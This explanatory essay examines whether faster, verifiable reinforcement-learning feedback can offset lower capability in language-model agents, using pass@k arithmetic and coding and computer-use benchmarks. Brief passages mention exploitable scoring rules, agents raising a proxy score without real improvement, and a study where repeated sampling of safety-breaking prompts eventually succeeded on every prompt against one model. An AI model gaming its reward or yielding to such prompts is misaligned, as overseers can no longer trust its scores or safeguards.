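# Can faster verifiable feedback make up for lower capability in AI agents trained by reinforcement learning?

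## What "faster" and "more capable" mean for a trained agent

A language model is a neural network that produces text. A language-model agent is a program that lets such a model take actions, such as opening a file or running a command. The model reads a task, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries a task and receives a score, called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

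For some work, a computer can calculate the reward by a fixed procedure, without human judgement. It can run tests on software, check a mathematical proof step by step, or measure a newly trained model's prediction error. Researchers call such a score a verifiable reward. With verifiable rewards, an agent can repeat a task as fast as the hardware allows, so a weaker agent might make up for its lower ability by collecting more scores in the same time. Whether it can depends in part on what "more scores" and "make up for" mean.

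### One coding task, from prompt to score

Suppose a date-handling software library crashes when a program adds one year to 29 February. An agent receives the bug report and a copy of the code, and must produce a patch, a set of changes that fixes the fault. It searches for the function that adds years, reads it, edits two lines, runs the code, reads an error message, edits again and submits. Each action with its result is one turn. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes the general scheme, in which turns continue until the agent signals that it has finished or reaches a maximum number of turns, and a verifier then assigns a final score of 1 or 0.

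The verifier is the program, or sometimes a second model, that computes the score. In coding it usually runs unit tests, short programs that each call one part of the code and compare the result with the expected one. In SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tasks, tests that failed before the patch must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass (Ding, Tong and colleagues, *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, 2026). For the date library, the first group might be two tests about leap days, and the second might be the library's other 200 tests. A patch that repairs leap days but breaks time zones scores 0, and so does a patch that is one character short of correct. The score also depends on factors outside the patch, such as installed packages, network access, and memory and time limits.

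One complete try at the task, from prompt to scored result, is an attempt; many papers call it a rollout.

Reinforcement learning aims to find a way of choosing actions that earns the highest average reward. When the reward comes from a verifier, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) describes the reward in RLVR as typically sparse, meaning that it is zero at every step except the last. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) defines a version in which a correct response earns +1, an incorrect one earns −1, and every word fragment in the response gets the same value. A search that found the right function therefore gets the same score as an edit in the same response that caused an error. Training uses the score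 to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model before this training is called the base model. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), described RLVR as the major new stage of language-model training in 2025.

A model picks its word fragments partly at random, so two attempts at the same task can end differently. The probability that a single attempt is correct is the pass rate, p. It depends on the task, the agent and the grader, as Milletarì and Kundu stress in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), so another agent may be much more likely to fix the same bug. They also show that an average pass rate can hide large differences between tasks. In their example, an agent has a pass rate of 0.2 on one task and 0.8 on another. It meets the first task three-quarters of the time and the second the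 rest of the time, so its average pass rate is 0.35.

Coverage, written pass@k, is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. With k = 1, it equals the average pass rate. It rises with k because more attempts give the agent more chances at tasks it solves only occasionally.

### Four ways to collect rewards more often

"Sampling the reward more often" can refer to four changes. The simplest is to score the same answer again. If the verifier is deterministic, running the 202 tests again on the same patch returns the same verdict and so adds no information.

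Real test suites come close to this ideal. Ding and colleagues reran 1,929 recorded evaluations from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which a coding agent modifies its own code and promotes versions based on test results. They ran each patch six times. Only 23 of the recorded verdicts disagreed with all six reruns, and neither the choice of the best agent nor the ranking of the system's variants changed. Tests for other software are less consistent. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research attributing 2–16% of test failures in large projects to flaky tests, which pass or fail unpredictably with no change in the code. In those projects, a second run helps show whether a failure was real, but it doesn't change the quality of the patch. Trainers can also filter out inconsistent tasks before training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with three reruns in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*,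 which left them with 3,472 tasks.

The attempt rate is the number of scored attempts an agent completes in an hour, counting parallel copies. If writing a patch takes ten minutes and the tests take two, one copy of the agent makes five attempts an hour and sixty copies make 300. Each attempt can produce a new patch, so each score can add new information. Either writing or checking can limit the rate. In the theorem-proving experiments of *RLVP* (2026), the graphics processor was nearly idle while an ordinary processor verified each proof step.

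An agent can also check its work more often within an attempt. On the date bug, it might run the library's tests after every edit and read the error messages, instead of submitting an untested fix. More attempts cannot always replace interaction within an attempt. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to find the director's name with one search and use it in a second, so an agent allowed only one search per attempt cannot look up the answer, however many attempts it makes. They therefore measure two budgets, the number of attempts and the number of rounds of interaction allowed in each.

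Checks within an attempt may just inform the agent, as error messages do, or they may also serve as rewards for individual steps during training. Li and colleagues built step-level rewards by returning to a chosen point in an attempt, trying another action from there and comparing the two final test results. With equal training time on the same hardware, their agent solved 41.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a selected subset of SWE-bench, while an agent trained on final scores alone solved 36.7%. In that setting, training on the extra branches evidently helped more than spending the same hours on ordinary attempts.

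Finally, the training procedure can update the weights more often, which is separate from making more attempts. In Li and colleagues' full runs, the agent made 24,000 attempts, excluding replayed branches, and the procedure updated the weights 4,000 times, or once for every six attempts. Zhu, Xia and colleagues collected 8,192 attempts at a time, eight at each of 1,024 mathematics problems, then split them into smaller batches for the updates. More updates on the same attempts may extract more from the old scores, but they add no information about which patches pass. An agent can also make thousands of attempts with no update. If nothing carries over between attempts, attempt 5,000 then has the same chance of success as attempt 1.

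### Speed, persistence and capability

A trained agent's speed is its attempt rate, and its persistence is whether it keeps making scored attempts after failures. Its capability is what it achieves with a small, fixed number of attempts, which the pass rate measures on a single task. An agent that could make 300 attempts an hour but stops at its first failure is fast but not persistent, while one that works on the date bug for a month at one attempt a day is persistent but slow. Either agent's individual attempts could be good or bad.

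Persistence and capability need to be distinguished carefully, because an agent can also recover from mistakes within an attempt. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a small model, Qwen3-4B, before and after reinforcement learning by putting both versions in the same intermediate positions and rating their next actions. The trained version chose better in only 46.8% of positions on a coding benchmark and 42.8% in a grid-navigation game. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just beforehand, the figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Training had improved recovery from errors much more than the average move. Across their benchmarks, the trained models' advantage also shrank when the models had only a few turns, and on some tasks it reversed.

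This kind of recovery happens before the final score, so it raises the pass rate and counts as capability, whereas persistence starts only after an attempt has failed. A pass rate therefore means little without its turn limit, because two agents could have the same pass rate with a limit of five turns and very different ones with a limit of fifty.

### The dog mind and the fast mind

Vernor Vinge considered whether speed can substitute for ability in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay on machines that surpass human intelligence. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind of human quality that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would be more than a higher clock speed. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He gave no argument either way, but his phrasing strongly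 suggests that he thought the answer was no.

Vinge added in a parenthesis that things might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before running it fast. An agent that makes many attempts with fixed weights resembles the dog that is only sped up. When training changes the agent's weights in response to its scores, it does a sort of rewiring, though how far that rewiring reaches is an open question. Vinge's dog also has no verifier, so if it had one good idea in a thousand years, nothing in the story would pick that idea out.

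The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the distinction more fully in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster; at ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom also described a collective form, in which many smaller intellects work together, and sixty parallel copies of a coding agent are closer to this than to one fast mind. Parallel copies and a fast mind differ in how long they take to return a result. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives the example that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner.

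Bostrom thought that quantity is a poor substitute for quality in some domains. He suggested that an office building full of hack writers might not produce the equal of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. He expected quantity to substitute least well on problems with many interdependent parts and no independently verifiable solution steps. A coding task with unit tests is partly verifiable. The tests verify the finished patch, which helps a great deal, but they do not by themselves show which of the agent's steps were sound.

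Bostrom also distinguished between direct and indirect reach. A system's direct reach covers the problems it can solve as it is, while its indirect reach covers those it could solve after taking the time to develop something better. He held that all three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, however much their direct reach differs.

### Two tests of substitution

There are similarly two tests for the weaker agent. The first is whether the faster, weaker agent solves the same tasks as the stronger one in the same time. This test counts only the tasks with a correct answer when time is up, regardless of earlier failures. The second is whether the weaker agent ends up able to solve those tasks in one attempt. For this test, the number of attempts it can make per hour matters only as a means of training.

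An agent can pass the first test and fail the second. It may find a correct patch on its sixtieth attempt, but if its weights don't change, it is no more likely than before to fix the next bug of the same kind. An agent can also pass only the second test, if it needs a month of training to match a stronger agent's pass rate and the stronger agent finished the work on the first morning.

Results on one test are also weak evidence about the other. Milletarì and Kundu point out that pass@k measures repeated sampling from a model as it is, and neither predicts nor bounds what the model can achieve after training. They tested a model on simulated business tasks before and after reinforcement learning, and its average pass rate rose in all five areas, by between 0.039 and 0.145. With twenty attempts per task, the two versions scored almost the same, so those results alone would barely have shown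 the improvement.

In an invented example, a weak agent and a strong agent both work on the date bug, with the same software tests and turn limit. The weak agent has a pass rate of 2% and the strong agent 40%, so in 100 attempts they would submit, on average, 2 and 40 correct patches. The 2% is the weak agent's chance of success on each attempt at this bug. Extra attempts would not help an agent that averages 2% because it always solves two bugs in a hundred and never solves the other 98. The weak agent passes the first test if, by making more attempts, it delivers a correct patch as quickly and dependably as the strong one. It passes the second if it raises its own pass rate from 2% to 40%.

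## What limits how often an agent can be checked

The cycle time is the time from the start of one attempt at the date bug to the start of the next. In that time, the model generates a patch, a machine runs the patched code, and the verifier scores the results. The system then resets the environment, restoring files, packages and databases so that the next attempt starts from the same state. When an agent takes many turns, generating and running alternate, and both count towards the cycle time.

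Suppose an agent takes 60 seconds to generate a patch, and checking it (running, scoring and resetting) takes another 300. One copy of the agent then completes a cycle every 360 seconds.

| Change | Cycle time | Attempts per hour | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 s | 10 | 1 |
| Infinitely fast model | 300 s | 12 | 1.2 |
| Check ten times faster | 90 s | 40 | 4 |
| Both | 30 s | 120 | 12 |

An infinitely fast model would save only the 60 seconds of generation, which is one-sixth of the original cycle, so the rate would rise by a factor of 1.2. Once the check is ten times faster, generation takes up two-thirds of the cycle, and an infinitely fast model would triple the rate. Both limits follow from Amdahl's law. If a change makes a fraction f of the cycle s times faster, the rate rises by a factor of 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s), which cannot exceed 1 / (1 − f) however large s becomes.

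This limits a weak agent whose main advantage is that it writes quickly. If the strong agent also needs 60 seconds to write a patch, and both wait for the same tests, the weak agent can make at most 1.2 times as many attempts per copy, but its pass rate is a twentieth of the strong agent's. Fast writing helps more when writing takes longer than testing. If the strong agent takes ten minutes to write a patch and the tests take two, an agent that wrote instantly could make six times as many attempts.

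### Parallel copies

Sixty copies of the weak agent, each with its own environment, make 600 attempts an hour, although the first score still takes six minutes. This works well for software because a developer can store the environment as a container, a packaged copy of the files and programs, and start as many containers as the hardware can hold. Starting a fresh container also resets the environment.

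Shared hardware limits how often each agent can be checked. If all sixty copies send their patches to one test machine that runs eight five-minute checks at a time, the machine can complete at most 96 checks an hour, and adding copies only lengthens the queue.

More copies do not help when each step needs the result of the previous one. Fifty independent attempts take six minutes on fifty copies. But if the agent needs fifty revisions and has to read each test result before writing the next revision, the work takes five hours whether there is one copy or sixty.

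Training updates must also run in sequence, because each one starts from the weights the last one produced. Li and colleagues' full runs contained 4,000 updates. If each update waited six minutes for fresh attempts, a full run would take 400 hours, or nearly 17 days. Running more copies would give each update more attempts to learn from but would not shorten that time. Trainers can shorten the wait by using attempts generated with slightly older weights, but quick attempts then tend to return first, which can bias training towards quick actions.

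### Conditions for practice

In a passage that Willison quoted in November 2025, Karpathy argued that the best predictor of whether AI can learn a task is how far it can "practice" that task. He said the environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that the agent can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score any attempt. These conditions correspond closely to the parts of the cycle. A task can fail on any one of them. For example, a perfect score function is of little use if the environment takes a week to reset.

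The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), concentrated on the check. Some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve, such as a sudoku. Others go the other way. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but it would take years to find out whether the diet benefits a general population. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

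- people agree on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the score tracks the quality of the solution closely;
- the score can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

The second and third determine the attempt rate. Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance. Checking code by reading it is tedious, but good test cases can check any number of solutions once somebody has written them. The two tests about leap days are an example, since every later attempt at the date bug uses them.

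"Law" is a strong word for Wei's evidence, which is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and models have solved most of them so far. He notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the sample contains few hard-to-verify tasks and cannot show how much worse AI would have done on them. He also hasn't measured anything that would justify "proportional". His more modest claim, that speed of iteration explains why digital progress has been faster than physical progress, fits the arithmetic of the cycle well.

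### Patel's case of computer use

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that a domain has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that many copies of an agent can attempt the same task in parallel against a simulator that behaves identically each time. He thinks this matters because models need enormous numbers of examples during training. He had argued earlier that reinforcement learning extracts less information per sample than supervised learning.

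His example is computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The outcomes are easy to verify, for instance by checking whether an item appears in the order history. Yet progress seemed to him much slower than in coding and mathematics. He grants that this is partly due to other factors, including a shortage of good visual training data and the amount of a model's memory that video uses. He thinks the underrated reason is that a thousand coding agents can each have an identical container, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising the same checkout on its site.

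People who build computer-use benchmarks have met the same obstacle. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, describes 108 long tasks that run on 31 web services, including imitations of email, banking and team-chat sites. The developers hosted these services themselves to avoid anti-bot blocks and because live sites change their layouts and keep histories that nobody can reproduce. In one task, the agent files an expense claim, for which it must find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, and react to a message that arrives while it is working. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours.

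Whether progress is still slow depends on the length of the task. It is not slow on short desktop tasks, where Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August and the leading agent at 90.2%. On the long tasks, the best model in June completed 20.6% and had a partial score of 54.8% for the checkpoints it reached. By late November Steel, which tracks published results on the benchmark, listed 31.4% completion for Claude Opus 5 and 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. It also listed 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, in a run for which Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. The benchmark's tasks also changed between releases, which may account for some of the rise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison on the subset of tasks that need no internet access, with partial scores of 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for its successor, GPT-6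 Astra.

The newest results come from a different set of long professional tasks, Agents' Last Exam V1.1. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* leaderboard lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9%. Long computer tasks could fairly be described as "slow" in June, but that description no longer fits well, although the best agents still fail more than half of them.

These scores do not show whether Patel's explanation was right. He expected rapid progress once developers had good copies of common applications to train on, and it came, but more capable general models could also have produced it. The failures that *OSWorld 2.0* reports also suggest that a lack of such copies is not the only obstacle. Agents handled individual clicks and edits well, but they lost track of stated constraints, missed information that arrived partway through a task, and spent under 7% of their effort finding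 and repairing their own errors. An agent that had practised on the live Amazon site might well make the same mistakes.

Long tasks also limit how often an agent can practice. Claude Opus 4.7, with maximum thinking, needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the original OSWorld, so each attempt would be slow even with a perfect copy of every website. In OpenAI's latency simulations, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, or one and a half attempts an hour for each copy of the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower and took about 75 minutes, so a weaker agent will not necessarily get more attempts in the same time. Running more copies of an agent in parallel does not reduce the cost of each attempt. Simular, which helped build the benchmark, reported a cost of $15.70 per task for its own agent, and at that price a thousand attempts at a single task would cost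 $15,700.

### Cloned applications and simulated worlds

Patel considers two ways around the problem, one of which is to clone the applications. He says this is slow manual work now, but expects it to become much easier once models can write faithful copies themselves. He adds that rebuilding a complex application is itself a good training task for coding. The construction of *OSWorld 2.0* supports his point about manual work. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks. They learned each piece of software, prepared the files and wrote the scoring code, and then two other people worked through every task from start to finish. When the developers had a language model propose tasks, it produced unrealistic files, shallow workflows and scoring rules that an agent could exploit, so they used it only for ideas. Training needs both the applications and realistic tasks to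 do in them, and copying the applications may be easier for a model than inventing the tasks.

Patel's other suggestion, which he calls "dreaming" and describes as much more speculative, is for the model to build a simulation of its own work and practise there. His precedent is EfficientZero, a game-playing system. He writes that it would probably beat a human novice if both had two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. It does this by playing dozens of simulated games for each step in the real one, so it needs little real experience but a great deal of computing.

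In one robotics experiment, fast simulation made up for an algorithm that needs a lot of data. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained a controller for a four-legged robot with PPO, an algorithm that discards each batch of experience soon after learning from it and so needs more experience than methods that reuse old data. They ran thousands of simulated robots at once on a single graphics processor. The controller learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in twenty, and the team then transferred it to the real robot. They reported that training was several orders of magnitude faster than in earlier work. That figure compares whole training set-ups, so it does not isolate the effect of the algorithm. Still, PPO's need for more data was evidently no great handicap when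 simulation produced data so quickly.

The result depended on a simulator accurate enough that walking learned in it also worked in the real world. Engineers can write equations for the mechanics of legs and ground, but nobody has equations that accurate for customers or voters. An agent trained in a poor simulation of these people learns behaviour that succeeds in the simulation but may fail with real people.

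### Work that nobody can replay

Patel's hardest cases are building a business, winning a court case and helping a candidate win an election. An election has an excellent verifier, because the count is objective and official and takes seconds to read. But the campaign takes months, and it can't be reset because the voters remember it. A thousand copies of the agent also can't each run the same campaign among the same voters, so nobody can change one speech, hold everything else fixed and see whether the result changes. An agent fixing the date bug, by contrast, can change one line and rerun all 202 tests.

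Laboratory work is partly grindable, because a laboratory can start again with fresh samples and test many side by side. But if each experiment takes a month and depends on the result of the last, the laboratory can complete only twelve rounds a year, however fast the model designs them.

When outcomes are slow, people often use a faster measure instead, such as an opinion poll, a month's sales or a test on cells in a dish. An agent can then make more attempts in the same time, but the faster measure meets Wei's fourth property less well because it tracks the real goal less closely. A weak agent trained on it may quickly raise its score without getting better at the real goal.

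Patel says AI companies are betting mainly on another answer, which is that a model that practises on enough replayable tasks may become so good at learning within a single session that it can handle a campaign or a company on its first attempt. He doubts this but considers it an open empirical question. As evidence for his doubt, he cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models trained on short contexts can get worse on long ones.

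Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026), in *No Reset*, tested a small part of that bet by removing the reset between tasks in two existing task sets. In a single session, an agent worked through up to 20 assistant tasks on a simulated smartphone, or up to 40 software issues from one repository. The conversation and the agent's own files carried over from task to task. The tasks and graders stayed the same, so the researchers could compare each result with the same agent's result from a fresh start.

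Without resets, two strong models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, stayed on average within 1.7 and 0.3 percentage points of their scores with resets. A third, DeepSeek v4 Pro, lost 5.9 points. Consistency fell more than average scores. On the software issues, GPT-5.4's average score changed by only 0.2 points, but the share of issues it solved in all three runs fell by 7.6 points. Every model also did less work per task because it reused what it had learned or written, sometimes including mistakes. One agent wrote a script that stopped fetching contacts after 130, then relied on it in later tasks. Runs that used scripts with such a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked whether they had retrieved everything.

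Froger and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, on the same assistant tasks in two ways. The first was ordinary training, in which each task starts fresh. The second placed the model in the middle of a long session, with about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of history, and had it continue through six more tasks. Each task's reward depended mostly on its own outcome and partly on the outcomes of later tasks. On the software issues, which neither method had included in training, the untrained model solved 25.6% in sequence. The ordinarily trained model solved 24.4%, so its training did not carry over to long sessions, while the model trained with the second method solved 42.0%. Most of the gain came from practice with a long history, since a version trained with the history but only one task at a time solved 41.3%.

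Practice on isolated tasks failed to transfer even to a string of similar tasks, which supports Patel's doubt. But practice in long sessions did transfer, from phone errands to software repair, and the companies are hoping for this kind of generalisation. The training still relied on saving the state of each session and running eight different continuations from it to compare their scores, which can't be done with a real company or campaign.

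## Repeated attempts by an unchanged model

If an agent's weights stay fixed and it keeps nothing from one attempt to the next, its pass rate p on the date bug never changes. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

This is coverage, or pass@k, for a single task. The weak agent, with p = 2%, has an 18% chance of at least one correct patch after 10 attempts, 64% after 50 and 87% after 100. The strong agent, with p = 40%, reaches 87% after four attempts.

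Let E be the average number of attempts up to and including the first correct one. The agent always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and has to start over. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. If each attempt takes time t, the average time to a correct patch is t/p. The weak agent needs 50 attempts on average and the strong agent 2.5, so the weak agent must make 20 times as many attempts per hour to match the strong one. This break-even speed-up is the ratio of the pass rates, 40/2.

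Twenty attempts with a 2% success rate produce 0.4 correct patches on average, the same as one attempt by the strong agent at 40%. But the chance of getting at least one correct patch is only 33%, because sometimes more than one of the twenty is correct and the extras don't help. Matching the strong agent's 40% chance takes about 25 attempts.

This difference matters when the extra attempts come from parallel copies. In the earlier example, where a cycle took six minutes, the strong agent finishes in 15 minutes on average. A weak agent that ran its attempts one after another, each in 18 seconds, would also average 15 minutes. Twenty parallel copies of the weak agent, each taking six minutes per attempt, would average 18 minutes, and it would take 25 copies to average 15. Even if the agent wrote each attempt instantly, it would make only 1.2 times as many attempts in the same time, so most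 of the speed-up would have to come from parallel copies or faster tests.

The same arithmetic applies to money. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes cost-of-pass, the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success. The weak agent produces a correct patch more cheaply if each of its attempts costs less than a twentieth as much as the strong agent's.

### What an average pass rate hides

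Fresh attempts by a fixed model at a fixed task are independent, so the formula holds for a single task. But it does not work on an average pass rate over many tasks, which is usually all that developers know. The three invented sets of tasks in the table all have an average pass rate of 2%.

| Pass rates in the set | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
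| 2% on every task | 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 4% | 2% | 18% | 76% | 97.5% |
| 50% on 4% of tasks, 0 on the rest | 2% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

In the last set, the agent solves nearly every task it can within five attempts, and more attempts never take it past 4% of the tasks. A developer who saw only the 2% average would expect to solve 87% of the tasks with 100 attempts at each.

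The middle row is closer to what researchers find. On any single task, the chance of continued failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts, yet the average over a benchmark improves much more slowly, roughly as a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that the power law appears when enough tasks have pass rates close to zero. The easier tasks are solved early, so the remaining ones are increasingly very hard. If every pass rate is 2%, about 34 more attempts halve the remaining failures, however few are left, but if the rates are spread evenly from 0 to 4%, halving the failures eventually requires doubling the total number of attempts.

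The data included 128 mathematics problems and 159 prompts designed to make models break their safety rules. Llama 3 8B was the one exception to the power law. Its curve rose faster because all 159 prompts worked on it within the permitted number of attempts, so it had no group of very hard cases.

A run of 100 failures also doesn't show that an agent can't solve a task, since an agent with a pass rate of 2% has a 13% chance of failing 100 times in a row. An agent that keeps trying may therefore use most of its budget on tasks it will never solve.

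Recent benchmarks show how much an agent's pass rate varies from task to task. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), which tests agents on visual software, one agent solved 11 of 29 game-development tasks on its first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three. If its pass rate had been the same on every task, it would have solved about 22 within three attempts.

*CWE-bench* (2026) gave agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks in repairing security flaws. GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks and only some of them on 44, so retries helped it little. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was far less consistent, passing all four attempts on 92 tasks and only some of them on another 92. Its single-attempt pass rate was 6.6 percentage points lower than GPT-6 Astra's, but within four attempts it solved 73.6% of the tasks, against 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The weaker model caught up here without any speed advantage,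 because retries could fix more of its failures.

How much that inconsistency matters depends on whether a verifier is available when the agent does real work. *Bank-World* (2026) ran two models eight times on each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, a Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times, while an Opus model solved 17 at least once and six all eight times. The Gemini model does better if a verifier can pick out a successful attempt, but consistency matters more if the bank has to accept the first attempt.

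### Brown's experiment and the guessing objection

The best-known test of repeated attempts is Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*. Its models are long out of date, but its design is still a good template. The researchers gave each model the same prompt many times, kept the attempts isolated from one another, and counted a task as solved if any attempt was correct. To estimate coverage, they generated N attempts per task, counted the correct ones, C, and calculated the chance that a random selection of k attempts would include at least one of them:

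If C of N attempts are correct and k of the N are chosen at random without replacement, the probability that at least one chosen attempt is correct is 1 − (number of ways to choose k from the N − C wrong attempts) / (number of ways to choose k from all N).

If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, the estimated chance that at least one of k = 3 attempts succeeds is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The estimates for each task were then averaged, which avoids the mistake of putting an average pass rate into the formula.

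DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an openly available model, solved 15.9% of the 300 software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The record for a single attempt at the time was 43%, by a system that combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison somewhat favours the weaker model, because the record-holder had only one attempt at each issue, but it is the right comparison when the stronger agent has time for only one.

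The gains were also much smaller than they would have been if every issue had the average pass rate of 15.9%. Five attempts would then have solved 58% of the issues, rather than the actual 29.6%, and 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them.

Even so, at the prices of the time, five attempts per issue with DeepSeek cost only $10.80 for the whole set. In the same agent software, one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24.0% of the issues and cost $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% and cost $51.

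At equal amounts of computing, whether a smaller model did better than a larger one depended on the task. Brown and colleagues compared the versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The smaller one had higher coverage on two sets of mathematics word problems and a set of formal proofs, but the larger one was almost always better at competitive programming. All eight models in the older Pythia family, which had little training on code, solved none of the competitive programming problems even with 10,000 attempts at each.

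Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of problems from the MATH dataset with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) suspected that lucky guesses explained part of such gains. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so thousands of guesses will hit a good many of them. The researchers built a baseline that never reads the question and submits the most common answers in the training set, starting with the most frequent.

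This baseline beat every Pythia model. With 1,000 attempts, Llama-3-70B covered 97% of the problems, compared with 73% for 1,000 blind guesses. A mixture of 10 attempts by the model and 990 guesses reached 91%, so most of the benefit of sampling came from the first ten attempts. Yona and colleagues also read ten correct answers from Pythia-12B and found faulty reasoning in nine. Brown and colleagues had found valid reasoning in over 90% of the correct answers they read, but those answers came from a stronger model on easier problems.

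The objection is convincing for tasks with short answers from a small set. It does not apply to the 56% on SWE-bench Lite, because no list of common patches would fix a tenth of all bugs, and Pythia's score of zero on competitive programming suggests that luck alone rarely produces correct code. Coding results still need a baseline, because an agent that passes a test on its thousandth attempt may have found something that a random search would also have found.

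All of these figures also assume a verifier that picks out the correct attempt. On MATH, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised Llama-3-8B's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9% to 98.4%. When Brown and colleagues instead chose the final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. These methods often failed to pick the correct answer even when one of the attempts had reached it.

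### Larger budgets across model generations

Newer agents work for hours on a task, so researchers now tend to measure success against the total number of tokens an agent may use, whether in one long attempt or several shorter ones.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares three Anthropic models and three OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Most of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They let each model submit up to 999 answers within one attempt. In one condition, the feedback confirmed only that the answer had been saved, and in the other it showed whether the answer was correct.

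Repeated submission helped on all five main benchmarks. From the first submission to the best level reached, scores rose by between 6 points, on hard mathematics, and 17 points, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Telling the model whether its answer was correct raised the gain on the exam from 9 points to 25, but on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark similar to SWE-bench, only from 13 to 16.

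The SWE-Bench Pro runs also show why repeated attempts eventually stop helping. With feedback, models made 90% of their gains within three submissions. Of all the runs, 69% ended in a correct patch and 31% ended because the model had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Only 0.3% reached the limit of 30 million tokens. The researchers' software stopped the repetitive runs, so some might have recovered if allowed to continue. Still, models evidently failed to produce new ideas much more often than they ran out of tokens. Submissions within one session are not independent, because the model can see its earlier answers and may keep producing similar ones.

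Starting afresh gets around this, but with a fixed total budget, each attempt gets fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues calculated the effect of splitting the same total token budget equally among ten separate attempts. At the largest budget, average success rose from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, from 65.7% to 72.0% on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam. On the two software benchmarks, splitting helped only near the top of the budget range, which for SWE-Bench Pro meant more than 23 million tokens in total. At smaller budgets, each attempt was too short to make progress.

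On all five benchmarks, the newer models gained less from splitting than the older ones did. On the hard mathematics set, which had only twelve problems, the three newest models all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. These results mean that fresh attempts help a weaker model more, at least on tasks where it has some chance of success.

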